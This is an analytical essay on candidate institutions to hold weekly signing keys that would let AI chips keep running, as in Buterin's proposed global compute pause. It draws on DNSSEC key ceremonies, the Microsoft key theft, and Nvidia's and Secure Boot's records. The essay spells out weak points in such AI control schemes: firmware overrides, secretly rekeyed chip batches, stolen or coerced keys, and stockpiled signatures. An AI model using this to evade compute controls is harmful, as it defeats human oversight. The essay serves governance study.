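# Candidate institutions to hold authorization keys for global AI compute

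## What the keys control and what a key holder has to do

An authorization key for AI compute is a secret number that an institution would use to sign, at fixed intervals, a message that lets AI chips keep running. Compute means processing power, in practice the specialised chips in large data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. No such key exists yet. The idea comes from compute governance, a field that starts from the observation that chips are easier to control than software. Ansari, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), gives the usual reasons. A large training run needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A government can keep a chip from a buyer, which it can hardly do with an algorithm, and inspectors can count a chip's operations. The supply chain is also very narrow. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled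 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point to TSMC in fabrication, Nvidia in design and ASML in manufacturing equipment, so a rule binding a few firms would reach most of the relevant chips.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed giving such keys to international bodies in his blog post *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He was answering critics in AI safety who had told him that building defensive technology would not be enough if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be a few years away. They argued that somebody also had to be able to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin preferred legal liability for harm, but he would support the chip scheme if liability proved too weak.

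Under Buterin's proposal, every industrial-scale AI chip would contain a trusted component that lets the chip keep running only if it receives a signature from each of three major international bodies every week. Buterin did not name the bodies, but at least one would have no military affiliation. The aim is a soft pause that would cut the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, giving people time to prepare.

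The same three signatures would work on every chip in the world. Buterin calls this device independence, and it is the most politically important part of the design. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and he expects any government that passes safety rules to exempt its own forces. With device independence, nobody could quietly keep a favoured user switched on while other chips stopped. He suggests that chips could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would rule out private ones. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan US bill of July 2026, would let one government choose the targets. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order leading AI firms to shut down or slow models that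 the government judged too dangerous.

Buterin's other reasons are more practical. Leaving out consumer hardware avoids putting kill switches in laptops, and having to fetch a signature every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them. The quality of AI has depended on compute through several generations, so a limit on compute should stay useful longer than a rule written for one type of model. He concedes that the scheme is a stopgap, since a laptop may do in five years what needs a supercomputer now. He also argues that merely having the capability would burden developers little until it is used, but that is true only if key holders deliver the signatures on time every week for years.

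### One week's signature

A digital signature uses a pair of numbers called a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to turn a message into a signature. Anyone may know the public key and use it to check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. Knowing the public key does not help anyone forge a signature. An expiry date is part of the signed message. Under an m-of-n rule, a chip checks for valid signatures from at least m of n listed keys. A 3-of-3 rule requires all three holders to sign, while a 2-of-3 rule would let any two of them keep the chips on.

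Buterin left the details open, but the design implies how an ordinary week would go. Suppose the message says, in effect, "all chips, week 32". Each of the three institutions decides whether to sign. If it agrees, its staff sign the message with its private key, which would sit inside a tamper-resistant device in a vault, and publish the signature. Data-centre operators copy the three signatures, a few hundred bytes in all, onto their own networks; a site without an internet connection can bring them in on a storage device. Every chip carries the three public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. These keys and the circuit that checks the signatures are the chip's root of trust. The circuit checks the three signatures, confirms that week 32 comes after the last week it accepted, and extends the chip's permission to run by seven days.

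If one institution withholds its signature, no command goes out. The chips run until the current permission lapses, and then stop or slow down. The pause therefore begins up to a week after the decision and ends when the institution signs.

The design uses permissions that expire because a stop command is easy to block. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) notes that a chip's owner ultimately controls what information reaches it, so the only dependable remote off-switch is a permission that runs out. Some designs do send a stop signal, such as the one in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), where an external monitor triggers the shutdown. That may suit operators who want to restrain an AI system in their own building, but it does not work when others want to restrain the operator.

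Ansari describes a RAND Corporation design in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. Buterin's figure of 90 to 99% refers to a cut in all the world's compute, including machines outside the scheme. If c is the share of world compute in covered chips and r is the fraction of performance those chips keep, the cut is c × (1 − r). With r at 1%, a 90% cut requires about 91% of the world's compute to be in the scheme, and a 99% cut requires all of it, including consumer machines. A 99% cut is therefore unachievable unless covered chips stop completely, and even then at most 1% of the world's compute could be outside the scheme.

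A missing signature counts as a refusal, whether the key holder chose to pause or was stopped by a strike, a power cut or a lapsed budget. A key holder therefore has to sign every week without fail and, if it decides to pause, withhold its signature for 52 to 104 weeks in a row while governments and companies press it to give in. Under 3-of-3, any single holder can start a pause, which lasts until all three agree to end it. Its length depends on the holder that holds out longest, and the risk of an accidental pause depends mostly on the least reliable holder. Because one refusal is enough under his rule, Buterin can ask for only one holder without military ties. Under 2-of-3, two military-affiliated holders could keep every chip running over the third's objection.

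### Who signs in the other designs

Offline licensing is the proposal most similar to Buterin's scheme. A chip works fully only while it holds a valid signed licence, a meter counts its use, and a throttle cuts its performance when the licence runs out. In O'Gara and colleagues' version, one signature permits a fixed amount of work, such as a number of operations, and the licence can carry the identity number of the one chip it is for. They regard the choice of issuer as mainly a question of policy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) has a central authority issue the licences, either a national regulator or a treaty body. That authority could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had moved to a prohibited country or had links to a prohibited owner, so it would have the power to choose among users, which Buterin wanted nobody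 to have.

Embedded off-switches divide the permission much more finely. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes placing thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to an "authorizer", whose signature covers only that number. The signature adds to the circuit's allowance, which each operation reduces and which starts from zero whenever the chip powers on. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a thousand circuits per chip, a million chips, and two licences per circuit per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day. He leaves open who the authorizer should be, but mentions domestic regulators or the parties to an international agreement.

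The number of signatures required matters for the choice of institution. An organization can produce one signature a week by hand, in a locked room with witnesses, but two billion a day require an automated service. Whoever writes that service's rules then effectively decides what gets signed.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would allow a signature to do more. Petrie and colleagues propose putting a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to check what the chip is doing and, optionally, enforce rules. A signature might license general use of a chip, approve one particular training run, or change the rules themselves. The proposed signers are mostly states. Some purposes would require a signature from any one government on a list, and others from a majority or all of them. When a licence expires, the chip could fall back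 on a baseline that always permits small clusters or workloads already approved as safe, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. A body that signs new rules would act more like a legislature than like an operator who can only pause computing, and it would need a similar mandate.

Licences for single chips could stop one offender and spare a hospital. Buterin's signature can only stop everybody, and a holder may hesitate to withhold it when the whole world would suffer. But a licensor needs to know who owns which chip, and every owner then has a reason to lobby it. International bodies tend to have small staffs and quarrelsome members, and choosing every week among those members' companies would probably overwhelm them. The common signature looks like the better fit for such bodies, but its uniformity is easy to lose by accident. Petrie recommends different keys for different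 batches of chips, to limit the damage from a theft. That is sensible security, but it would also let the signers favour one batch over another.

### How far the hardware has come

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) said there is no actual red button. Versions of the licensing technology exist, such as the licences Intel sells to unlock extra functions on some of its processors, but none was built to resist an owner as determined as a state.

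Ansari, writing in April 2026, graded twenty mechanisms on a scale from deployable today to speculative. Hardware off-switches were graded "requires R&D", which means plausible but without a working prototype. Control of training runs by several signers got the lowest grade, speculative. Ansari's open problems include what should happen when a signatory does not respond and how to choose the signatories, which are not questions chip engineers can settle. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. A programme that began now would thus mature between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034, and the covered share c would stay low until then. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate of under a year for licensing through firmware, the software built into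 existing chips, but it would give much weaker protection.

Location checking is the first part of this machinery to reach the market. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported an account by Bill Foster, a US congressman. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could build the tracking that a pending bill, the Chip Security Act, would require. In March, the industry's trade association had called those mandates "potentially infeasible". On December 1, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of its products for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The tool serves one government, and it reports where a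 chip is but does not control whether the chip can run.

### Four jobs that proposals run together

Controlling compute through authorization keys involves at least four jobs, which call for different skills. Writers on compute governance often speak of "the authority", as if one body did them all. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, have a single body set the limits on compute, certify the hardware and oversee firmware updates.

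Whoever designs and makes the chip builds in the root of trust by deciding which public keys it will accept. A batch with different keys, or with no checking circuit, would escape the scheme however well the signers behaved. Device independence prevents exemptions at the moment of signing, but not at the factory. A key holder needs vaults, backups and reliable staff to keep the key, and judgment and nerve to decide whether to sign. Buterin would pause compute at early signs that a near-superintelligent AI is beginning to risk catastrophic damage, but he sets out no procedure for recognising those signs. Each holder would need a source of evidence and a rule for acting on it.

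The last job is to check whether the chips in a data centre contain the circuit, and whether anyone is running a large stock of chips without it. Buterin relies on random inspection, while other researchers want evidence about the work the chips do. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes taps on a data centre's network that could let an inspector later challenge the operator to prove what the machines had been doing, even though the two sides share almost no trusted hardware. This too is still research. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

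From here on, a key holder is an institution that controls one key and decides whether to sign. It may hire a custodian for the vault and leave manufacture and inspection to others. Separating the decision from its execution has a theoretical precedent. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) models a system in which the people affected by an AI agent vote on its operation with a special currency, and a signed compute licence then carries out the result. The model deliberately excludes catastrophic harm, where the paper argues that a fixed safety ceiling must override any vote. The separation is still useful here because an institution with poor computer security but an excellent record of refusing governments can remain a candidate, since security is easier to hire than the willingness to refuse.

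### Four tests for a candidate

Independence means that no government, company or funder can force the body to sign or to withhold its signature. Formal independence is what the body's statute protects, and actual independence is how the body behaves under pressure. The two can differ widely. Technical competence means the ability to carry out routine signing and to judge evidence about dangerous AI. Geographic balance means that no country or bloc dominates the body. It matters more here than in most international work because, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, the main chip firms are mostly in the United States and allied countries. China and others would start with no control over the root of trust, and would have little reason to accept keys that the same bloc controlled. Past conduct is what the body did when it last held a comparable power.

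| Test | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Independence | Who appoints and dismisses the head, and on what grounds; who pays, and whether one payer's withdrawal would cripple the body; whether its host state's courts could order it to sign |
| Technical competence | Whether it already runs a service that cannot miss a deadline; whether its own staff can assess AI evidence or must borrow experts from the companies |
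| Geographic balance | How votes and senior posts divide among regions; whether both the United States and China take part; whether it could sign from more than one country |
| Past conduct | Whether it has ever used, or refused to use, a power to stop something valuable; what its members did to it afterwards; whether it published its reasons and its mistakes |

These tests should be applied differently rather than simply added into a score. Every holder must meet a minimum standard of reliability in signing, because under 3-of-3 one careless holder can halt the world's AI chips by accident. Geographic balance depends partly on the three holders together, since three institutions that each lean towards a different region may do as well as three that are each perfectly mixed. Where an institution's past conduct and its statute disagree, the conduct deserves more weight. But very few institutions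 have ever held a power like this one, so many candidates will have a thin record, and a clean record may only mean that nobody has yet put the institution under serious pressure.

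## What it takes to keep and use a signing key

Keeping the key is the only part of the job that an organization already does in public. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Since 2010 its top level, the root, has carried digital signatures under security extensions called DNSSEC. These let resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, tell genuine answers from forged ones. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through its IANA function. Resolvers store the matching public key, much as Buterin's chips would, and they also depend on fresh signatures. If the signatures expired, resolvers that check them could stop finding signed names.

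### How ICANN uses the root key

The root key signs only the working keys, which Verisign, the US company that maintains the root zone, uses to sign the directory's contents. The root key can therefore stay offline almost all year. ICANN keeps it in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that hold a private key and sign with it without revealing it. The HSMs are in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Taking the key out of storage requires a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists four in a normal year, each held to sign three months of working keys.

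Verisign explains that preparation starts a month or two before the ceremony, when it sends IANA a file of the public keys for the next calendar quarter. On the day, staff and witnesses pass through a locked ceremony room into a safe room. Two safe controllers open the safes, one of which holds small deposit boxes. According to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*, each box needs two keys, one held by the ceremony's administrator and the other by a "crypto officer". The box contains a smart card, and any three of seven cards will activate an HSM. The HSM signs the file, and everything goes back into the safes.

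The crypto officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community, whom ICANN calls trusted community representatives. Each site has seven, and at least three must attend, according to Ondřej Filip's slides on the ceremonies. Seven other volunteers hold shares of a recovery key in case ICANN has to rebuild from a backup. An outside auditor also attends. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* provides an archived live broadcast and separate audit footage of the ceremony at Culpeper on April 30, 2026. IANA had kept the next day free in case something went wrong.

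This lets outsiders check that the key signed what it was supposed to sign and then went back into its safe. The witnesses vouch for the procedure but have no say in whether another quarter's signatures are issued.

### What has gone wrong

On February 11, 2020, the day before the ceremony was due, staff doing routine maintenance at El Segundo found that they could not open one of the safes. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, IANA's head, Kim Davies (2020), announced a postponement and noted that the complete replica in Culpeper was available if the repair took too long. Technicians started work on Friday, and by Saturday afternoon they had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*). The ceremony took place that evening, a little over three days late. The delay did no harm because the signatures were for a quarter that would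 not begin for another six weeks.

The pandemic was a more serious test. Domain Incite reported that signature checking would have begun to fail in July 2020 without another ceremony. ICANN moved the April ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo, where its staff were, and kept the volunteers away. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reports that four volunteers sent their deposit-box keys to staff members, who stood in for them. The Register (2020) reported that ICANN had also considered drilling the boxes open. At the ceremony, ICANN signed nine months of keys instead of three, and the next ceremony did not take place until February 2021. The service kept running, but for one ceremony the volunteers' physical control over the cards depended on the honesty of the staff they were meant to check.

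Changing the root key has been harder than using it. Every resolver that checks signatures must have the new public key before the old one stops signing. ICANN planned its first change for October 11, 2017, but postponed it two weeks beforehand. Verisign, which had shared new data relevant to the decision with ICANN, agreed in CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) that caution was right. The change went ahead on October 11, 2018. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) reported that only a handful of resolvers had problems and that two internet providers had outages.

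The second change came on October 11, 2026. ICANN had published the new key 21 months earlier, and said that by July more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted it. Four days after the switch, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan, but said it was looking into reports that some systems were affected. JPRS, the Japanese domain registry, relayed the announcement in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) and gave January 11, 2027 as the date for revoking the old key. ICANN used each of the first two keys for eight years and now aims to change keys every three years.

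Equipment caused one of the delays. According to slides from NOG.fi, ICANN generated a replacement key in April 2023 but abandoned it because that model of HSM was reaching the end of its life. It made another key on new devices a year later. This delayed ICANN but did little other harm, since no resolver relied on the abandoned key yet. A compute key holder would be in a much worse position if the matching public key were already in the permanent memory of millions of chips. Before any chip left the factory, the holder would need a tested way to move its private key to another maker's devices.

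### What weekly signing would add

ICANN holds four key ceremonies a year and needs three crypto officers at each, or 12 attendances from a pool of 14 volunteers. Weekly ceremonies would need 156 attendances, or about 11 trips per person, which is more than the volunteer system would support. An institution that signs weekly would need paid card holders who live near the vault. They would be easier to assemble, but also easier to find and threaten.

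Reliability has to rise too. Suppose each of three holders misses a given week's deadline with probability p, independently of the others. Under 3-of-3, the chance of at least one accidental stoppage in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^156. If p is one in a thousand, the chance is about 14%. Getting it below 1% requires p to be about one in 15,500. ICANN has held more than 60 ceremonies without letting the root's signatures run out. That is an excellent record, but 60 successes are far too few to demonstrate such a low rate, since they are statistically compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%. The calculation also understates the risk because it leaves out events, such as a war or a pandemic, that could stop all three holders at once.

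ICANN protects against such events by keeping a stock of signatures. After the ceremony of April 30, 2026, Verisign had enough to last until the end of September. After the ceremony of April 23, 2020, held during the pandemic, the stock lasted until the end of March 2021. An institution that signed weekly and kept no stock would have had to meet 41 times between the April 2020 ceremony and the next one.

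Key holders could sign months ahead, but this would delay any pause. A chip in Buterin's scheme would accept a signature made in April for use in June, even if the signer had since changed its mind. If a key holder has released signatures for the next L weeks, data-centre operators can feed them to the chips one at a time, so a decision to pause takes up to L weeks to take effect. The delay could reach five months on ICANN's ordinary schedule. It could have exceeded 11 months on the pandemic schedule, by which time the dangerous training run that prompted the decision would probably be over. Under 3-of-3, the delay depends on which refusing holder has the smallest stock of released signatures. One institution that signs weekly could therefore still start a prompt pause if the other two had signed ahead, but the scheme would depend on that institution for its speed.

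A small reserve of signatures seems worthwhile. A holder that always released signatures one week early could absorb a fault like the jammed safe, which took just over three days to fix, but a pause would then begin within two weeks instead of one. The holder could also sign several weeks ahead, keep the signatures sealed, release one each week, and destroy the rest if it decided to pause. This would protect against strikes and illness without delaying the pause. However, anyone who seized the sealed signatures could supply that holder's part of the permission for as many weeks as the signatures covered, so they would need nearly as much protection as the key.

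If k of n cards activate the HSM, someone must control k card holders to force a signature or stop n − k + 1 to prevent one. Under ICANN's three-of-seven rule, these numbers are three and five. That suits a service whose worst outcome is failing to sign. During a compute pause, though, the pressure would mostly be to sign, and coercing three card holders would be enough. A four-of-seven rule makes both numbers four, but requires a larger quorum every week. Neither rule helps much if all seven card holders live under one government. Both of ICANN's sites are in the United States, and a compute key holder with the same arrangement could lose both sites to a single government order.

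Unlike ICANN, a compute key holder would also have to decide each time whether to sign. It is probably safest to give that decision to a separate body, which would vote and put the result in writing. The card holders would then confirm only that the document was genuine before activating the HSM. If they could also judge the merits, a few technicians would have an unintended veto. After a hundred uneventful weeks, the vote is likely to become a formality, so members of the deciding body should have to review current evidence about AI risk before each vote.

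The key holder must be able to sign promptly when a pause ends. Through the one or two years in which it deliberately withholds signatures, it therefore has to keep the vault staffed, the HSMs maintained, and the card holders in practice.

### The key stolen from Microsoft

ICANN's troubles were all with access. The best account of a case where someone other than its holder used the key is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US body of officials and industry experts that investigated major security failures.

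Microsoft used signing keys to issue tokens, short digital passes that tell an email server who a user is. In May and June 2023, intruders used one of these keys to forge tokens. The US Cyber Safety Review Board assessed that the intruders, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, were affiliated with China. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

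Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed the removal when work to strengthen its consumer key systems ran into difficulty. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let tokens signed with it open business and government mailboxes too. As a result, the board judged, the key gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

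The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion on June 15, when its security staff noticed unusual access to the department's mail. The next day, an alert rule the staff had written themselves went off. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to buyers of a premium licence. The department told Microsoft on June 16. Microsoft at first suspected ordinary stolen passwords and took ten days to realize that someone was signing with its key. It then listed 46 hypotheses about how the theft had happened, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer. Nine months later, it still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key. Microsoft had published a probable cause in September 2023 and told the board that November that the account was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until March 2024.

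The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and noted that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft is one of the richest technology companies in the world, so a candidate's size and technical reputation are weak evidence that it can keep a key safe. The way it handles retirement dates, logs and its own mistakes is a better guide.

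Theft of a compute key would be even harder to notice. The true holder signs every week, and a thief has no reason to sign anything until the holder stops. The theft could stay hidden for years, until the first week of a pause, when a valid signature appeared that the holder had not made. Buterin's suggestion that chips require proof of publication on a public blockchain would let everyone see that signature, but the chips would still accept it.

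The 3-of-3 rule gives some protection against key theft. If only one institution refuses to sign, a thief with that institution's key can undo the pause, but if all three refuse, the thief needs all three keys. A holder that agrees with a pause therefore has good reason to withhold its own signature too.

### When an algorithm fails

Even perfect custody of a key does not help if someone finds a way to forge signatures without it. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, shows how quickly confidence in a scheme can fall. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets widely used cryptographic standards, had been considering HAWK as a possible standard. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced in May 2026 that HAWK was one of nine schemes to reach the third round, after 18 months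 of evaluation.

On July 28 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours of work. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving it was a drastic loss. One cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the attack appeared, according to a timeline by Qtonic Quantum (2026). Confirmation could be quick because the attack came as a program. Anyone could run it against a weaker version of the scheme and watch it recover keys, as the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026).

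Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the episode can also count as a success for public testing. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), takes this view, arguing that the world is already moving to new algorithms, so it is a good time for AI to become skilled at breaking them. That is persuasive for software, but a chip whose checking circuit accepts only one algorithm cannot switch to another. If AI chips had used HAWK in this way, every chip in the field would still have depended on the weakened algorithm after it was withdrawn.

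A few months later, on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement (Anthropic, 2026), NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and the public faces no immediate threat. Both companies nevertheless moved up the replacement of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. They had told the US government first, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods. A key holder outside the US might therefore learn that its algorithm was failing some time after the US government, which is one of the governments most interested in the key holder's decisions.

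The root key offers little experience of changing algorithms. October's switch replaced one key with another and kept the same algorithm, as APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) notes, and even that took 21 months from the new key's publication to its use. ICANN keeps each new key on standby for about two years so that it can switch early in an emergency. Chips with permanent keys would need a similar backup built in when they are made. The maker would have to include a second public key for each holder, based on different mathematics, and a circuit to check signatures against it.

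If the chip accepts a signature from either key, a forger can attack whichever algorithm is weaker. If it requires both, a forger has to break both algorithms, but losing either key halts the chips. The second key could instead stay dormant until an authenticated message activates it, but then whoever can send that message has power over the whole scheme. Requiring both signatures looks best for a holder with good backups. Weekly signing also makes it easy to use signatures built on hash functions, the basic tools computers use to fingerprint files. These signatures are a conservative choice because they rest on well-studied assumptions. They are slow to make and can take up tens of kilobytes, which is a nuisance for a busy website but hardly matters for one message a week.

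### Minimum capacities

A candidate that lacks any of the following would need to hire a custodian that has it, or build it before the first chip depends on its key.

- At least two complete vaults in different countries, each with its own HSMs and able to sign alone. A replica that depends on staff flying in may be out of reach when the holder needs it.
- Seven trained card holders within reach of each vault, any four of whom can sign, with security for them and their families. The people who decide whether to sign should be a separate group.
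- An outside auditor, a broadcast of each signing, and a public record of every signature. The holder should also watch for signatures it did not make and report them at once.
- Secure funding for at least three years, since a pause could last two and might begin when the holder's funders are angry with it. The budget has to cover new HSMs: the four that ICANN destroyed in 2026 had been in service for between four and a half and seven years.
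- A backup of the key that staff have actually restored in a rehearsal, on another maker's equipment as well as their own, and a second key on a different algorithm whose public half is already in the chips.

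## Chipmakers and industry consortia

Even with a secure vault and trained staff, a key holder cannot authorize compute unless the chips accept its signature. Chipmakers are therefore the first candidates to consider, since they would install any other holder's keys and could also hold keys themselves.

### How a public key gets into a chip

Petrie would hardwire the public keys into mask ROM, a kind of memory whose contents are set by the same masks, or stencils, that print the rest of the chip. Every chip printed from one set of masks would therefore carry the same keys. A chipmaker that wanted a secret batch with different keys would need at least one different mask and help from people at the foundry. If the keys were instead written into one-time fuses after manufacture, someone could write the wrong ones, by accident or on purpose.

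Outsiders would still need to check the chips. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and then taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips. If someone has altered a fraction f of the chips, a random sample of k will include at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. If 10,000 chips out of a million (1%) were altered, a sample of 299 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Destroying 299 chips would be a small loss. But the formula assumes that inspectors draw from everything the factory made, and a chipmaker working with its government could withhold the altered chips, so inspectors would also need the foundry's production records.

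Firmware is a bigger weakness. Chips run only firmware that their maker has signed. If the weekly check is part of that firmware, the chipmaker can sign an update that skips it, and so can single-handedly let chips run without the three holders' signatures. Licensing through the firmware of existing chips has this problem. Removing the chipmaker's override requires building the check into circuitry that no update can change, which means waiting for a new generation of chips.

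### How an Nvidia chip proves what it is

Nvidia's data-centre chips already contain related machinery. Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, they have supported confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is working on it. Customers use it to run sensitive work on other people's machines, so they need to know that the distant chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. The procedure for finding out is called attestation:

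1. At the factory, the chip gets its own private key, which never leaves it, and Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, a fixed circuit checks that Nvidia signed the firmware, and the chip records a fingerprint of what it loads.
3. The customer's software sends a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number and the fingerprints, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
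4. The customer checks the signature, follows the chain of certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, and compares the fingerprints with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

Nvidia holds the root of the certificate chain for its devices. In the chain described in NVIDIA's documentation for its network switches, a root authority certifies an intermediate authority at headquarters, which certifies an issuer for each manufacturing facility, which certifies the devices. For the separate security chips in some of its equipment, NVIDIA (2026) does not support attestation certificates from anyone else. Intel's attestation service checks Intel's own processors but forwards the evidence from an Nvidia chip to Nvidia's verifier. Outsiders have had trouble understanding the system; Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, had to piece the design together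 from scattered and incomplete information.

In attestation, the chip signs and an outsider checks the signature, which is the reverse of licensing. Inspectors could use attestation to help confirm that a chip is a model with the checking circuit, but they would have to trust Nvidia's root key. A government that suspected Nvidia of leaving out the circuit would have no reason to believe Nvidia's certification that it was there.

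### At least five roots

In early 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power and that Google's and Amazon's provided much of the rest. AMD and China's Huawei had smaller shares. A scheme that slowed only Nvidia's chips to 1% of normal performance would cut world AI compute by roughly 60%. Buterin's minimum cut of 90% would require covering about 91% of that compute, so Google and Amazon would have to take part, and probably AMD and Huawei too.

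Each of the five controls the root of trust in its own chips, so a global scheme would need all five to build in the same three public keys. Google and Amazon run many of their chips in their own data centres, so they can easily deploy new controls, but others would find it hard to verify them. Alphabet, Google's parent, already uses something like location tracking on its own AI chips to guard against theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Huawei is the hardest case because US sanctions have cut it off from TSMC, so it relies on Chinese factories, which foreign inspectors could enter only with Beijing's consent.

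### Microsoft's signature on other companies' computers

Secure Boot, which spread to most PCs with Windows 8 in 2012, is the nearest working precedent for one company signing for an industry. A PC with Secure Boot checks a signature on the first software it loads, before the operating system starts. Nearly all PC makers install Microsoft's public keys, so Microsoft signs this software for the whole market, including the small program that starts many versions of Linux, a competitor to Windows. Linux developers have tolerated this for more than a decade, partly because users can usually turn Secure Boot off, which a compute scheme could not allow.

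Microsoft can also withdraw approval by adding old software to a list that PCs refuse to run, but it has been reluctant to do so. In January 2022 it fixed a flaw in the Windows boot software but did not block the older versions, which still carried valid signatures. In March 2023 the security company ESET described BlackLotus, a criminal tool that used those versions to get past Secure Boot. Microsoft released a block that May but left it optional at first, because it would have stopped older recovery disks from working. An update in August 2024 blocked too much and left some PCs that had both Windows and Linux unable to start Linux. Microsoft's hesitation even over a block aimed at criminals is unsurprising, because every refusal by a company in this position affects paying customers, and withholding a signature from all the world's AI chips would be far harder.

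Above Microsoft's keys is a platform key, which belongs to the PC maker and controls who may change the other keys. *PKfail* (2024), a study by the firmware-security company Binarly, found that makers including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro had sold machines with test platform keys. American Megatrends, a firmware supplier, had created these as samples and labelled them "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one had leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone who had it and could get privileged access to an affected machine could approve malicious boot software, however well Microsoft guarded its own keys. The practice went back to 2012, so PC makers had missed or ignored the label for twelve years.

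An outside institution that held a compute key would relate to the chipmaker as Microsoft does to a PC maker. The institution would have to inspect the chipmaker's key handling as well as its own.

### Nvidia's record

Nvidia has sold chips with a throttle before. In February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card meant to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halve the mining speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit in some configurations.

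In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. It demanded, among other things, that Nvidia remove the mining limit from its cards. The group also leaked two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to disguise malware. The certificates were not the root keys for Nvidia's chips, which the company presumably guards more closely, but the break-in still counts against Nvidia as a custodian. The group's demand also shows that people whose chips are deliberately slowed will put pressure on whoever controls the limit.

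Nvidia has faced political pressure from both the United States and China. In 2025 Foster, the US congressman, planned a bill to track exported chips and stop them from starting up without a proper licence. He told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules, had a back door. The regulator cited American calls for tracking. Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

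Reber argued that a built-in control is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states will eventually find. He did not object to optional software that the owner controls. His argument is a serious objection to Buterin's scheme. Spreading the power over three keys makes it harder to force the chips on, but under 3-of-3 an attacker who disables one holder can still turn them off. Reber's statement also suited Nvidia's business, since the company had Chinese customers to reassure.

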